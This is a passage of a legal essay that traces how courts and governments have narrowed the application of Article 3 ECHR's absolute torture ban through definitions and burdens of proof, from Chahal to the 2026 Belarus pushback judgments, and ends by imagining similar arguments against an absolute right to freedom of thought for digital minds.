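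Britain relied on that remark when it tried to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist, to India, where police had tortured him on an earlier visit. The government said he was involved in terrorism and argued that Article 3 implicitly allowed a state to expel someone who threatened national security, even if he might be tortured. In November 1996 the Court rejected this argument by twelve votes to seven, holding that Chahal's activities, “however undesirable or dangerous”, were irrelevant. The dissenters agreed that a state could not ill-treat a dangerous man itself, but they would have let it weigh the danger he posed against the risk he would face abroad.

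Britain tried again after the London bombings of 2005, this time by intervening in another country's case. Italy wanted to deport Nassim Saadi, whom a Tunisian military court had sentenced in his absence to twenty years for terrorism. Britain asked the judges to weigh the threat a person posed against the risk he would face if deported, and to demand stronger proof of that risk when national security was at stake. In February 2008 all seventeen judges of the Grand Chamber refused both requests. They reasoned that any danger Saadi might pose did not make the Tunisian police less likely to torture him.

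That is a good answer to the second request, since how dangerous a man is has no bearing on how much proof of torture a court should demand. It is a weaker answer to the first, because two separate facts can still be weighed against each other, as when a judge weighs a newspaper's freedom against a politician's privacy. The judges' only argument against balancing itself was that Article 3 is absolute, but by 2008 none of them was willing to give that claim up.

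### Babar Ahmad and Sanchez-Sanchez: a softer approach to extradition

British judges made the next attempt to bring balancing back. In *Wellington*, a case about extradition to the United States, Lord Hoffmann argued in the House of Lords that the desirability of extradition could help determine whether a punishment was severe enough to be inhuman. Two of the five Law Lords objected that the ban could not be absolute unless the standard for inhuman treatment was constant (Mavronicola 2026, *Absoluteness affirmed and absoluteness denied*).

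In *Babar Ahmad* (2012), the Strasbourg court ruled against men whom the United States wanted for terrorism offences. They had argued that life imprisonment without parole and years of isolation in a maximum-security prison would breach Article 3. A seven-judge section refused to weigh the risk of ill-treatment against the reasons for removal, as the Grand Chamber had in *Saadi*. But it then added that the Convention does not require states to impose its standards on other countries, so treatment that would breach Article 3 in Europe might not be severe enough to prevent an extradition.

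On this reasoning, the same cell could be inhuman in Yorkshire but acceptable in Colorado. Mavronicola objects that applying Article 3 to an extradition imposes no duty on the United States, only on the country that hands the prisoner over. She suspects the judges were covertly weighing how desirable the extradition was. Even if she is wrong about that, her objection is right, because a prison's location doesn't change how its conditions affect a prisoner.

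The Grand Chamber dropped the distinction in *Sanchez-Sanchez v United Kingdom* (2022), the case of a man wanted in the United States who also faced a possible life sentence without parole. It held that the severity threshold is the same at home and abroad, but it changed what a person resisting extradition has to prove. A European state that imposes a life sentence must offer the prisoner a review with proper procedural safeguards and a real prospect of release. A person resisting extradition must first show a real risk of life without parole, which Sanchez-Sanchez failed to do. If that risk is shown, the judges ask only whether the other country has some way of reviewing such a sentence, and do not examine all the safeguards.

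The Grand Chamber gave two reasons for this. One was that nobody can be sure of the sentence before a trial, which is a fair reason to ask for evidence. The other was that suspects should not escape with impunity. That may be a good reason to want extradition, but it has no bearing on how cruel the sentence would be, so it looks like the kind of consideration *Saadi* ruled out.

### The road to Chișinău

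On 22 May 2025, nine governments published a letter criticising the Court's decisions on migration, which they thought sometimes led to “the protection of the wrong people” (quoted in Mavronicola, 2026, *Symposium Introduction*). Denmark and Italy started the initiative, and Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined them (Berset, 2025, *Alain Berset on the joint letter challenging the European Court*). Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, replied that debate was healthy but that no court should face political pressure. Three months before the letter, the Grand Chamber had heard cases against Latvia, Lithuania and Poland over migrants they had sent back to Belarus, and it had not yet decided them.

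On 10 December 2025, twenty-seven of the Council's forty-six member states went further in a statement published as the UK Government's *Joint Statement to the Conference of Ministers of Justice*. They called Article 3 “an absolute right” but asked for the meaning of inhuman and degrading treatment to be “constrained to the most serious issues”, so that states could take “proportionate decisions” about expelling foreign criminals. In effect, they were asking for a definition narrow enough to give them the results a qualified right would have allowed.

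All forty-six Council of Europe states adopted the Chișinău Declaration on 15 May 2026. EIN's *New Council of Europe declaration clarifies ECHR interpretation* includes the full text. The ministers affirmed that Article 3 "permits no derogation, contains no exceptions, and allows for no legitimate interference". In the next paragraph, they said that its severity threshold must stay "high and constant", "avoiding unnecessary constraints" on extradition and expulsion. The dissenting Law Lords in *Wellington* had wanted a constant standard so that a state's wish to extradite could not affect it, but the ministers gave that wish as a reason for keeping the standard high.

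An early draft revived the *Babar Ahmad* passage on a lower standard for extradition, although the Court had rejected it in *Sanchez-Sanchez*. The drafters removed the conclusion that a lower standard applies, but the final text keeps the premise that the Convention does not impose its standards on other countries. It also keeps the fair-balance remark from *Soering* in its preamble and notes that the Court has rarely stopped a removal to a country with a long history of respect for human rights.

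The Declaration is not binding, but Needleman (2026), in *The Chișinău Declaration*, warns that it can still carry political weight. Strasbourg Observers found that it mixes support for change with support for the status quo, sometimes in one paragraph, and pointed out that the Court has the last word. Verfassungsblog's *Crossing a Line in Plain Sight* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, that governments should not define the rights that bind them. The Declaration is more troubling than the legitimate arguments states often make in court about what a treaty means, because three of the governments involved were awaiting judgment on the *instrumentalisation* of migration, meaning a hostile state's use of migrants to put pressure on another country. The ministers discussed that same question and said they looked forward to the Court's guidance on it.

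### November 2026: the migrants sent back to Belarus

In the summer of 2021 Belarus began helping people from Asia, the Middle East and elsewhere to reach its borders with Poland, Latvia and Lithuania. Guards in all three countries sent many of them back without considering their requests for asylum. The Polish case concerned 32 Afghans who had fled the Taliban. According to AIDA's *Access to the territory and push backs*, they spent weeks stuck between Polish and Belarusian guards, without food, water or shelter, before Poland forced them back. The Latvian case concerned Iraqi Kurds, some of them children, and the Lithuanian case four Cubans. Border Criminologies' *Legitimising migrant 'instrumentalisation'* (2026) recounts that applicants also said guards had beaten them with rifle butts or used electroshock devices on them.

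The three governments argued that Belarus was attacking them and that the migrants were themselves a security threat. Denmark, which intervened in support, argued that a migrant was an individual with rights but also “a hybrid weapon employed by the attacking state”.

The Grand Chamber gave its judgments on 24 November 2026. According to the summary that the Court issued to journalists, *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), removing someone to the state behind such a campaign does not “as such” breach Article 3. Before removing people, the authorities must identify those particularly at risk, either because they have an evident vulnerability, such as youth, illness or disability, or because they have a specific basis for claiming that removal would evidently expose them to a real and immediate threat to life or risk of serious ill-treatment.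 People in the second group must provide whatever evidence could reasonably be expected of them, though the Court said it would consider good reasons for not having it.

| State | Applicants | Did removal to Belarus breach Article 3? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Afghans | Yes, for one applicant (unanimous) | A temporary order from the Court was in force for that person |
| Latvia | Iraqi Kurds | Yes for the children and the relatives with them, no for the other adults (both unanimous) | The children were evidently vulnerable and needed their families |
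| Lithuania | Cubans | No (eleven votes to six) | None of them fell into either category |

Lithuania won on some points, but the Court found that Poland, Lithuania and Latvia had all violated migrants' rights in some way, as Tilles (2026) reported in *Poland, Lithuania and Latvia violated rights of migrants sent back to Belarus*.

The Court presented the judgments, with some justification, as protecting essential rights in a hostile setting. Heri (2026) reports in *On Instrumentalizing Migration* that the judges called Article 3 absolute “even in the most difficult circumstances” and said that treating human beings as instruments was an affront to the Convention's values. They did not accept that migrants lose its protection by crossing a border illegally, and they did not treat the children as part of an attack. The judges also faced a real problem, because if Poland had to admit everyone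 Belarus pushed across the border, Belarus could use Poland's own obligations to weaken Poland.

Critics say the same judgments turn the rule into an exception. Amnesty International USA, in *Europe* (2026), called them a "devastating blow" to the absolute prohibition of torture. The lawyer Dana Schmalz titled her commentary *Nur ausnahmsweise statt absolut* ("only exceptionally instead of absolutely", 2026). She acknowledges the Convention still applies, but says a migrant now must be either visibly vulnerable or very well advised by lawyers. The Polish result supports her, since the one applicant who won on removal already had an order from Strasbourg.

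The critics have the stronger legal argument. Previously, a state that wanted to return an asylum seeker to a third country without examining the claim had to find out whether that country would examine it properly. The Grand Chamber said this question “lacked pertinence” when the third country was running the campaign. But a government that uses refugees as a weapon is unlikely to give them a fair hearing, so the returning state has reason to expect danger and should still have to ask. Lithuania later accepted that the four Cubans needed protection from Cuba, granting them refugee status in 2023, but under the new rule its guards had not needed to ask whether Belarus would protect them.

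The words “evidently” and “immediate” also set a higher threshold than the real risk that was enough in *Saadi*. A man whose scars are under his coat, and who cannot explain in a language the guards understand why Belarusian police are looking for him, may face the same risk as someone who can. The guards still have an absolute legal duty not to send him back, but they may never learn that it applies to him.

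### Does the label protect the right?

In all these disputes, courts continued to say that Article 3 is absolute, but governments won concessions on the rules for applying it. The 1978 dispute concerned the definition of torture, and *Babar Ahmad* concerned the severity threshold. *Sanchez-Sanchez* changed what an applicant must prove. The Belarus judgments reduced what officials must check and again put a burden of proof on the person at risk. *Gäfgen* fits the same pattern because of its ruling on evidence and the light fines the officers received.

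This pattern could mislead in two ways. First, cases tend to become famous because they are hard, so these are weak evidence about the thousands of ordinary ones. Second, the scope of any rule can be disputed. Lawyers who can't argue for exceptions to a ban will naturally argue about what it covers, and not always to narrow it. In *Bouyid v Belgium* (2015), for example, the Grand Chamber held that police degrade a person in custody by slapping him even once.

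A fairer test is the reason the judges gave for drawing the line where they did. They are interpreting the right if the reason concerns what the treatment does to the person, but balancing without saying so if it is that the state would otherwise find the right too inconvenient. *Ireland v United Kingdom* passes this test, even if the judges underestimated the suffering. *Bouyid* passes easily, because the majority relied on the power that police have over a person in custody. Three dissenters thought the ruling unrealistic, and Mavronicola criticises them for using how often police slap people to judge whether the law should tolerate it. *Sanchez-Sanchez* passes only in part. The Belarus judgments fail, because the same removal to the same country would have required a fuller check if Belarus had not been trying to destabilise its neighbours.

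Still, calling the right absolute has made a difference. In 1996 seven judges would have weighed Chahal's possible torture against the threat he posed, and if the right had been qualified, the other twelve would have had to weigh it too. In the December 2025 statement, the twenty-seven governments addressed the right to family life, which is qualified, by asking for more weight on the seriousness of a foreigner's crime and less on his family ties. They could not openly ask for such weighing under Article 3, so they had to ask for a narrower definition. This got them some of what they wanted, but it was slower and the Court rejected parts of it. The Latvian children would have had a harder case to make if the judges had been free to weigh their safety against the security of a whole region.

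So calling a right absolute protects people well in clear cases, but in borderline cases the protection is only as good as the definitions and procedures. It is most useful to someone like Chahal, who everyone agrees is at risk and whom the state wants to remove anyway, and much less useful to someone whose risk nobody has checked.

### What narrowing would look like for freedom of thought

Suppose a treaty gave digital minds an absolute right to freedom of thought, and an authority then wanted to read some of those minds because it feared a weapon. Its lawyers would not need to ask for an exception, because they could argue that the inspector records only computation, meaning numbers in a machine, and that recording these is not reading the mind's thoughts.

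A court might be drawn to the argument that inspecting a digital mind's computation is not reading its thoughts, because this is sometimes true. An engineer who checks a memory chip for faults can handle the numbers that encode a mind's beliefs without learning what it believes. But an inspector looking for a weapon design records those numbers to find out what the mind is planning, so he cannot claim to have examined only numbers. A sensible rule would depend on what the inspector learns or tries to learn, not on what he examines to learn it. If a court instead allowed all inspection of computation, it could still call the right absolute, but digital minds would have almost no protection, since their thoughts may have no other physical form.

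If that argument failed, the lawyers could argue that a painless reading lasting a second falls below the threshold for an interference. They could also rely on the narrow interpretation of freedom of thought and claim that a chemical design is not the kind of conviction the right protects. On procedure, they could draw on the Belarus judgments. A court could hold that reading a mind during an attack is not "as such" a breach, so long as the authority first looks for minds that are evidently vulnerable or that can show a specific reason why a reading would harm them. A mind that does not know the inspector is coming could hardly show such a reason. Afterwards, it would have to use the authority's own logs to prove that the inspector had gone too far. If it won, it might get a small sum of money while the authority kept what the inspector had found.

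Such a ruling would probably come sooner for thought than it did for torture. When the Grand Chamber decided *Saadi*, the judges were constrained by thirty years of decisions on Article 3, and they all knew what torture was. The Court has decided very little about private thought, so the first judgment to define it could settle most later cases.

Denmark's argument would also be harder to dismiss. The migrants at the Polish border were not literally weapons, and the judges could say that treating people as instruments was an affront. But a hostile state could run digital minds that had moral claims of their own and were also designing its weapons, willingly or not. A court would then face someone who was both a person with rights and part of an attack. The danger a person poses is irrelevant to an absolute right under *Chahal*, but the Belarus judgments allow the hostile state's purpose to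 reduce how carefully officials have to look at each person before they act.
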